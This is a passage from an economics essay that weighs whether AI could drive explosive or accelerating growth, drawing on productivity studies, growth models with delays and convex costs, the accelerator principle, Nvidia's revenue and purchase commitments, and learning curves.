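American productivity has risen faster since those surveys. Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on both the J-curve and the factory research, argued in February 2026 that AI had reached the "harvest phase" of the curve after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a study of industry data for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the US productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but AI adoption explained little of the overall improvement. Gains were more widespread in the 1920s, when productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

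One possible reason is that many firms use AI without redesigning their work. A company that gives its staff a chatbot counts as a user even if it changes nothing else. Such a company resembles the early factories that attached an electric motor to their old shafts. In the 2021 factory survey, about 13% of plants used a specific AI technology such as machine vision, but only 2.3% of production relied on one. AI may also have had a small effect because it could not yet do enough of the work, and industry averages cannot separate the two explanations.

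### The cost of fitting AI to each task

Many plants have not found a use for AI that justifies its cost. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that the main barriers in 2021 were cost, cited by about 43% of plants, and the lack of a suitable use, cited by 28%.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* explains why cost can matter a lot even when AI can do a task. In its example, a bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking food quality. A camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop. A large industrial bakery could spread the same development cost over many more workers.

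The study applied this reasoning to 414 tasks that involve looking at things. AI could technically do about 80% of this work, but replacing people was worthwhile for only 23% of it, measured by wages. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If one supplier served a whole industry at competitive prices, the share would rise to as much as 88%.

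These figures use 2022 wages and assume that someone adapts an AI model to each task. An AI system that could learn a job from instructions, as a new employee does, would avoid most of that cost, though the firm would still have to connect it to records and equipment and check its work. Customisation costs therefore slow the adoption of specialised AI much more than they would slow the adoption of AI that could do a whole job.

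### Whether slow sectors would hold back growth

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Tyler Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. He is optimistic about the technology but doubts that the rest of the economy can keep up.

One of Cowen's arguments relies on the *cost disease*, the tendency of industries with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy. He thinks much of GDP already comes from government and subsidised sectors that will be slow to use AI well. Suppose these sectors make up 40% of GDP and do not grow, while the rest of the economy grows by 50% a year, so that GDP grows by 30%. If the slow sectors' share later rises to 80% because other goods have become so cheap, GDP grows by only 10%, although factories are expanding as fast as before.

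Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but replies that this would not stop physical production from expanding. He and Cowen could both be right, because Cowen forecasts GDP and Binder forecasts physical output.

Cowen poses a more direct challenge, arguing that bottlenecks limit the gains from AI. If AI finds ten times as many promising drugs but regulators approve the same number each year, patients get no more new medicines. Cowen also cites the *O-ring model*, in which the weakest performer determines how well a whole team does. Suppose making a product takes ten steps, and it is usable only if all ten succeed. If people get each step right 90% of the time, about 35% of the products are usable. If AI does nine steps perfectly and a person does the tenth, the share rises to 90%. Better AI then adds nothing unless it takes over the last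 step.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people stay in the process. Cowen has in mind AI that works alongside people, while Binder means AI that can replace them. Regulation could keep people involved even when AI could do the work without them.

Some slow sectors matter much more to physical growth than others. Steelworks can expand while universities and hospitals lag behind, but not without electricity, land and permission to build. Cowen's objection is therefore strongest for the sectors that provide these. Electrification itself depended on changes in how governments regulated utilities.

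Cowen also points out that American growth has rarely stayed far from 2% a year for long, despite enormous changes in technology, and that new technologies usually spread more slowly than experts expect. He still thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did. This historical record is good evidence about AI that makes workers somewhat more productive, but weaker evidence about AI that replaces them, because no earlier technology allowed an economy to manufacture its own workforce.

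### Whether AI workers would be like new recruits

Binder expects AI workers to spread through the economy more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A firm that hires an accountant gives her access to the accounts and tells her what to do, without having to redesign its offices. An AI system that could do her whole job could use the same documents, software and email. Binder thinks this applies especially to office work, and notes that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

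Firms could gain a great deal by putting AI into existing jobs before redesigning the work. AI workers could save on wages, and growth models commonly attribute about 70% of output to labour. By contrast, the first factory motors brought limited savings because they changed only how the factory got its power.

Unlike electric motors, AI could also do much of the redesign itself, including planning factory layouts, writing software and training staff. The architects and engineers David describes had to gain experience one project at a time, but a firm could copy an AI system that had learned to reorganise one factory and use it in hundreds of others. McElheran and her co-authors found possible evidence of such sharing. They estimate that AI use elsewhere in a firm raised output per worker by about 40% at plants that did not use AI themselves, though this estimate relies on the same questionable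 assumption as the 44% loss.

Some delays would remain. Managers would have to choose which decisions to hand over and who is responsible for mistakes. Their limited time would also restrict how many AI workers they could absorb at once. Testing a new process on a real production line takes time and spoils goods. In physical work, the firm also has to buy robots and often new equipment for them to use.

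Binder's comparison does not fit current AI. He has tried and failed to automate his own job, and a firm cannot treat a system as a recruit if a person has to divide up its work and check every result. Until AI can do whole jobs, the spread of electricity and computers is a better guide to how fast AI will spread.

### Whether new firms could bypass old ones

Firms that are slow to reorganise hold back growth less if new firms can grow without depending on them. Suppose new firms built around AI produce 1% of all output and double in size every year, while every older firm stands still. Total output grows by 1% in the first year, 7% in the fourth and 39% in the seventh. If the new firms started at 0.1% of output instead, this acceleration would come a little over three years later.

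The example supports Binder's view that slow diffusion only postpones fast growth. But it assumes that the new firms can build factories and obtain machines quickly enough to double every year, and that they do not depend on older firms for scarce supplies.

The factory data suggest that young firms do have an advantage, since AI use raised productivity at firms less than about 13 years old, which had fewer established routines to lose. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that new American mills led the switch from water to steam power, while few existing mills changed over. An earlier version of the paper, which covers lumber and flour mills from 1850 to 1880, attributes this mainly to the money that owners had already sunk into water power.

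The delay continued even as new mills opened, because many of the smaller ones started with water power and then had the same reason as older mills not to switch. A firm that builds a factory around human workers today could be in a similar position when AI can replace them. Office firms have less equipment to write off and could change faster.

New firms also cannot avoid regulators and public services. A company run entirely by AI would still need building permits and a grid connection, and a new drug company would face the same approval process as an old one. Starting new firms is a good way to get around reluctant managers, but it does little to speed up slow governments.

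### Whether AI direction could raise output tenfold

Physical output could also rise before robots are plentiful if AI directed human workers. In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do and give them specific advice. AI could also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. They estimate a tenfold increase in physical output, rounded down from 12, by combining a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and a doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. The first doubling is based on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.

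All three gains look too high for an economy that has not yet built more equipment. In growth models with commonly used exponents, doubling labour while capital stays the same raises output by only 62%, whether there are twice as many workers or each worker gets twice as much done. On an assembly line, the speed of the machines may limit the gain even more.

The tripling from better-run firms may count some gains twice, since the best firms may employ better workers. Experimental evidence suggests that the effect of better management is large but less than a tripling. McElheran and her co-authors cite a field experiment in Indian manufacturing which implied that raising management quality by one standard deviation makes a plant about 60% more productive. At that rate, a tripling would require an improvement of more than two standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average plant to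 the top 1%. In the American data, AI made management at older plants worse at first.

| Source of gain | Davidson and Hadshar | With today's equipment and a 60% gain from management |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.6 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.6 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.6 |
| Combined | About 10 | About 4 |

Even a fourfold rise would be extraordinary. It would require workers to accept constant monitoring, and 9% of the plants in the 2021 survey already named employees' attitudes as a barrier to AI. Davidson and Hadshar accept that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect how quickly firms could do this.

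This gain can happen only once, unlike growth from robots that build more robots, so the time it takes determines how fast the economy grows. A tenfold rise would produce explosive growth only if firms completed it within about nine years, and a fourfold rise only if they completed it within a little over five. If either took as long as factory electrification, it would add at most about 6 percentage points to annual growth.

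## Keeping output growth accelerating

Growth can be fast without accelerating. An economy that doubles every year becomes about 1,000 times larger in ten years, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. In *accelerating growth*, which economists also call hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 85% as long as the one before, the economy grows a thousandfold in just over five years.

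Growth at a steady 30% a year counts as explosive, even without acceleration. Binder's input-output calculation gives a steady rate because it holds technology fixed. But Binder expects technology to change radically within a few doublings, once AI minds vastly outnumber human ones. Builders and suppliers would then have to expand by a larger percentage each year than the year before.

### Why better technology would make growth accelerate

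A firm that builds an exact copy of its factory, with the same machines, workers and materials, should get twice the output. Every factory can use the same improved design, so the firm only has to pay for it once. An economy that doubles its physical inputs and also improves its technology therefore more than doubles its output.

Economists call this *increasing returns to scale*. Let X be all the inputs that investment can increase, and suppose output is Y = X^d. If d is 1, doubling the inputs doubles output. If d is 1.32, doubling them multiplies output by 2.5.

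When people invest a constant share s of output, inputs grow at a rate of sY/X. Since X equals Y^(1/d), this rate is s × Y^(1−1/d). Output grows d times as fast as inputs, so

dY/dt = d × s × Y^(2−1/d)

When d is 1, the yearly increase is proportional to output, so the growth rate is constant. When d is above 1, the growth rate rises with output. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same relationship for an economy with any number of inputs.

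They use Bloom and colleagues' (2020) estimate of how much extra research improves American technology. This improvement adds about 0.32 to the returns from physical inputs. Copying factories gives returns of 1, so d is about 1.32. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 18%, and the next doubling takes 85% as long, as in the example above. Taken literally, the equation predicts infinite output after six and a half years, so it can describe only a limited period.

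Growth does not accelerate like this today because investment can increase capital but not the workforce. Capital alone has returns of about 0.3, and technology adds 0.32, for a total of 0.62. Acceleration requires a total above 1, and AI labour would raise the total to about 1.32.

Erdil and Besiroglu think growth accelerated over much of history for a similar reason: more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. Population growth slowed in richer countries during the twentieth century, and economic growth stopped accelerating. They accept that economists disagree about how far to trust data on the distant past.

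### How delays and rising costs limit acceleration

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that investment delays make little difference to their results, but they tested delays only in a model with fixed technology. Delays hold back accelerating growth much more than steady growth.

With a fixed delay of τ years between investment and output, the growth rate g satisfies g × e^(gτ) = r, where r is the growth rate without the delay. If the delay is one year and better technology raises r tenfold, from 0.8 to 8, g rises only from 0.49 to 1.61. The table also gives results for Erdil and Besiroglu's gradual delay, in which part of each investment starts working immediately, and for a delay that shrinks as fast as r rises.

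| Frictionless rate (r) | Growth with a fixed one-year delay | Growth with a gradual delay averaging one year | Growth if a fixed delay starts at one year and shrinks as r rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1.61 | 2.37 | 4.9 |
| 80 | 3.21 | 8.46 | 49 |

A fixed delay has this effect because every plant that can open within the next year is already under construction. An invention made today can let builders start more plants, but it can't increase the number that open next month. If the delay is as long as the economy's doubling time, half the capital is unfinished and r must be twice the actual growth rate. If the delay is ten times the doubling time, r must be about 1,000 times the growth rate.

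The gradual delay looks less harmful, but it becomes less realistic as growth speeds up, because most of the capital in operation then comes from the small part of each investment that, in the model, starts working almost immediately.

Growth doubles when r doubles and the construction delay halves, as in the last column. An economy that halves the cost of its factories would also have to build them in half the time to double its growth.

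Build times do not automatically fall as technology improves. VerWey found that American chip plants took longer to build in the 2010s than in the 1990s, although chips improved enormously over those years.

Even so, better technology would speed up growth noticeably. Suppose r starts at 0.8 and doubles after every three doublings of capital, which is roughly what the 0.32 estimate implies. Without delays, capital would become 1,000 times larger in about four years, compared with nine if technology stood still. With a fixed one-year delay, it would take about eight years, compared with 14. If the delay shrank as fast as r rose, it would take about six. (These are rough figures that give each doubling its own steady growth rate.)

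Convex costs limit acceleration in a similar way, because the premium for building quickly rises as growth speeds up. With a quadratic cost and a timescale of one year, a tenfold rise in r, from 0.8 to 8, raises growth about fivefold, from 0.61 to 3.1. With the steeper costs that *GATE* assumes for computing, growth rises less than threefold, from 0.32 to 0.92. To avoid this loss, suppliers would have to expand faster without paying more per unit.

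### The accelerator principle

Accelerating growth also creates a risk for the firms that make capital goods. Their customers buy new machines mainly when they want to produce more than last year, so orders depend on how much output is rising rather than its level. Economists call this the *accelerator principle*.

Suppose an economy needs capital equal to one year's output, and ignore the replacement of old machines. Output starts at 100 and grows by 25%, then 50%, then 100%.

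| Year | Growth in output | Output | New capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 125 | 25 |
| 2 | 50% | 187.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 375 | 187.5 |
| 4, if growth slips to 50% | 50% | 562.5 | 187.5 |
| 4, if growth slips to 25% | 25% | 468.75 | 93.75 |

When output doubles in year 3, makers of capital goods have to triple their own output. If growth then falls to 50%, which is still extremely fast, their orders stop rising. If it falls to 25%, their orders halve, even though the economy is larger than ever.

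The effect is stronger further up the supply chain. Suppose the machine makers also need capital equal to a year's output. To raise production from 62.5 to 187.5 in year 3, they have to buy 125 of new equipment. If their orders are flat in year 4, they need no extra equipment, and the firms that supply them lose all that business. Replacement orders would reduce the loss, but they are small in a fast-growing economy because most machines are new.

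Suppliers of capital goods can plan for steady growth, because if output doubles every year, so do their orders. But if growth is accelerating and they expect the acceleration to end, they have a good reason not to build enough capacity for its peak. The resulting shortages slow everyone else's growth.

Fast growth also makes such mistakes less costly, as long as it continues. In the example, orders halve but return to their peak in just over three years if growth settles at 25%. If growth in a slow economy fell from 5% to 2.5%, orders for expansion would take about 26 years to recover. A supplier in a fast-growing economy should therefore worry more about growth stopping than about it slowing.

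### What Nvidia's growth suggests about overcapacity

AI chips are the best current test of whether suppliers will keep up with accelerating demand. Nvidia's revenue was $68.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026, 73% more than a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). Annual growth rose to 106% in the quarter to July, then slipped to 103% in the quarter to October, when revenue was $115.8 billion, compared with $57.0 billion a year before.

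The acceleration now seems to be ending. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That would be 91% more than a year earlier, or about 77% more without the extra week in that quarter. The forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products in China.

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year ending January 2028 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026). In August, Nvidia had forecast 70%. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) describes the August figure as an answer to critics who saw a bubble.

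If suppliers need capacity in proportion to Nvidia's sales, this slowdown would not reduce their orders for new equipment. After a year of 103% growth, orders for expansion would stay flat if growth fell to 51% and rise by nearly half if it fell to 75%. After a year of 75% growth, they would fall if growth dropped below 43%. Revenue is only a rough guide to the capacity needed, because it also reflects prices and better chip designs.

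Capital spending by the five largest American investors in AI infrastructure gives suppliers less reason for confidence. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, it rises by $374 billion (98%) in 2026 and by another $335 billion (44%) in 2027. Because the second increase is a tenth smaller than the first, firms that sell only to these customers would need to add slightly less capacity in 2027 than in 2026.

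Nvidia's forecast may be higher partly because it has customers besides the largest cloud companies. Its sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion a quarter, according to secwatch.observer, compared with $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies. A supplier deciding whether to expand has to judge whether this newer demand will last.

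Nvidia has publicly forecast shortages, not overcapacity. Kress said in August that supply would remain a bottleneck through at least the fiscal year ending in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026). But a company that wants its suppliers to expand has a reason to sound confident, and the forecast covers too short a period for suppliers to decide on that basis whether to expand. If construction of a chip plant starts in December 2026 and takes two years, the plant will open almost a year after that period ends.

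Nvidia has also made commitments to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion. At its gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia's sales in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion to supply. The commitments would cover more than three years of costs at that rate, or nearly two years if costs grew by 75% a year. Memory accounts for a large part of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported the $160 billion figure for memory when Nvidia released its July-quarter results.

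Purchase commitments from customers make expansion much less risky for a supplier. Suppose a memory plant costs $10 billion and earns $16 billion if the boom lasts but only $6 billion if it ends. Its owner needs at least a 40% chance of a lasting boom to expect to break even. If a customer guarantees enough purchases to bring in $9 billion even if the boom ends, a chance of about 14% is enough.

But the risk then moves to the buyer. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Critics call it "circular financing" when a supplier's money helps customers buy its products. If demand collapsed, Nvidia could lose sales, owe its suppliers for parts it no longer needed and still have obligations to its customers.

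Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) describes the whole AI boom as a bet that AI progress, demand for AI, and the supply of chips, power and data will all keep accelerating. Long-term contracts let a confident buyer take on the risk of that bet for a cautious supplier, but only while some buyer is rich enough to cover the possible loss.

The shortages of memory and gas turbines are weak evidence that suppliers fear overcapacity, because manufacturers may have held back out of doubt about the boom or may have failed to foresee it. Sales of ASML's lithography machines are particularly exposed to a slowdown in the growth of chip production, since chipmakers buy more machines mainly when they expand. One year of flat chip production could remove most of ASML's orders for expansion.

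New factories also account for only part of Nvidia's doubling, because AI firms could divert chip production from other buyers, which a whole economy could not do.

### Faster growth from methods that already exist

Some changes could raise the growth rate without new inventions. Binder has estimated how fast an automated economy could grow if firms chose production methods to suit cheap labour and expensive capital. He includes construction and shipping delays, but assumes that robots make them much shorter than they are today.

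| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better-run plants, cheaper equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Without offices and services for human workers, and with older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
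| With older methods for all comparable goods, better-run plants and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | About 5 months |

Rapid growth favours cheaper equipment, even if it wears out faster, because the money saved can earn a high return elsewhere. Suppose a machine that costs $100 loses 5% of its value a year, while a flimsier one that does the same work costs $60 and loses 20%. If capital earns 5% a year, the durable machine costs $10 a year in forgone returns and lost value, and the flimsy one costs $15. If capital earns 80%, the durable machine costs $85 a year and the flimsy one $60, so the owner does better to buy the flimsy machine and invest the other $40 in more capacity.

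Older production methods help for a similar reason. Over the past 70 years, American manufacturers have mostly replaced workers with machinery, which saved expensive labour but tied up more capital. Binder finds that the economy's maximum growth rate, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. A 1947 steel mill needed far more workers per tonne of steel than a modern one but less machinery, so it may be the better choice when cheap robots can replace the workers.

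Binder compares production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and chooses the cheapest mix for the only 97 of 398 sectors whose goods he considers similar enough to compare. He is most confident about products he can measure in physical units, such as electricity and metals. The rate of 1.12 relies only on these products. The higher rates also depend on comparing inflation-adjusted machinery sales across decades, which is much less reliable.

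Better management adds modestly to output. The best tenth of American manufacturing plants produce at least 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap, since much of the rest reflects prices, location and measurement error.

The estimates for equipment are the most speculative. Binder relied on the AI model Claude to judge how much cheaper each type of equipment could become before it stopped doing its job, and had no measurements to check most of these judgements. No one has measured how far firms would replace machinery with labour if robots cost 8% of today's wages, and the available studies cover much smaller changes in wages.

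None of these changes requires a scientific discovery. Firms have already used the older methods, and removing offices requires no new technology. Cheaper machines would need new designs, but engineers could base them on known materials and processes. Firms would still have to build the new plants and relearn skills lost since 1947.

Together, these changes could double or nearly triple Binder's growth rate, but only once. After every industry had adopted the best existing methods, the growth rate would be constant again. The higher rates also depend on fast construction. In the one-good formula, growth of 1.69 a year with an average delay of one year would require a frictionless rate of about 9.

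### Learning curves and new technology

For growth to keep accelerating after that, production would have to keep getting cheaper and faster. In many industries, costs fall by a similar percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as a *learning curve*. The savings come partly from practice and larger factories, which need no new technology, and partly from better designs and materials.

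In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to argue that each doubling of the robot population could take less time than the last. They collect estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The last column shows the equivalent cost saving from each doubling of production.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve costs | Cost reduction per doubling |
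|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

If the same resources can make twice as many robots, the robot population can grow twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that this growth rate would probably double after every one to five doublings of the population. The figure of three for the whole economy agrees with Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, but both use estimates from Bloom and colleagues, so the agreement adds little support.

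The table has no trustworthy data for robots themselves. Its figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish the data behind it. Learning curves are also hard to interpret when production grows at a steady rate, because it is difficult to separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time. If part of the saving comes from years of research and testing, doubling production every few months would leave less time for that work, so costs would fall less with each doubling.

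Cheaper robots alone would not double the growth rate, because robots and chips are a small part of the capital in Binder's automated economy. Factories, power stations and machine tools would also have to cost about half as much. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth could slow if some essential type of capital had a worse learning curve than robots.

AI researchers might learn more from each robot built than people do. Learning ten times as much would be equivalent to about three extra doublings of cumulative production. That would bring a large saving at first, but later doublings would not necessarily save more than before.

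Learning curves for cost also give little information about construction time. Davidson and Hadshar note that doubling the robot population in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of one to two years, a speed-up they put at 50-fold. They expect building this fast to cost far more and probably to require significant technological progress. Without faster construction, cheaper factories would speed up growth much less than their simple rule implies.

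Small machines could make both construction and production faster. Davidson and Hadshar point out that small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. In good conditions, rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as a reasonable limit on the doubling time of machines that can eventually rebuild the whole economy, perhaps through some form of nanotechnology.

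These examples show that physics allows rapid reproduction, but not that engineers can achieve it with machines that make steel or computer chips. Energy supply would also have to grow just as fast. A commenter on Forethought's note pointed out that solar panels add to the energy supply only after they have generated as much energy as was used to make them. Another replied that this takes about a year with current technology but could in principle take days, since plants such as duckweed double that quickly.

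Acceleration could also run into a limit nobody has faced before. Erdil and Besiroglu observe that growth sped up about 30-fold after the start of farming, until population growth became the limiting factor. From that history alone, they estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth rose tenfold. They think the actual chance of a bottleneck preventing explosive growth is lower, because they can find no specific resource that would run out soon enough.

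On their figures, the world has room for about 100 times as much built-up land and 1,000 times as much energy use. An accelerating economy would reach these limits quickly. In the example with a fixed one-year delay and a frictionless growth rate that doubles after every three doublings, capital grows 100-fold in about six and a half years. Unless each unit of output needed less land by then, a shortage of land would begin to slow growth even if factories could still be built faster.
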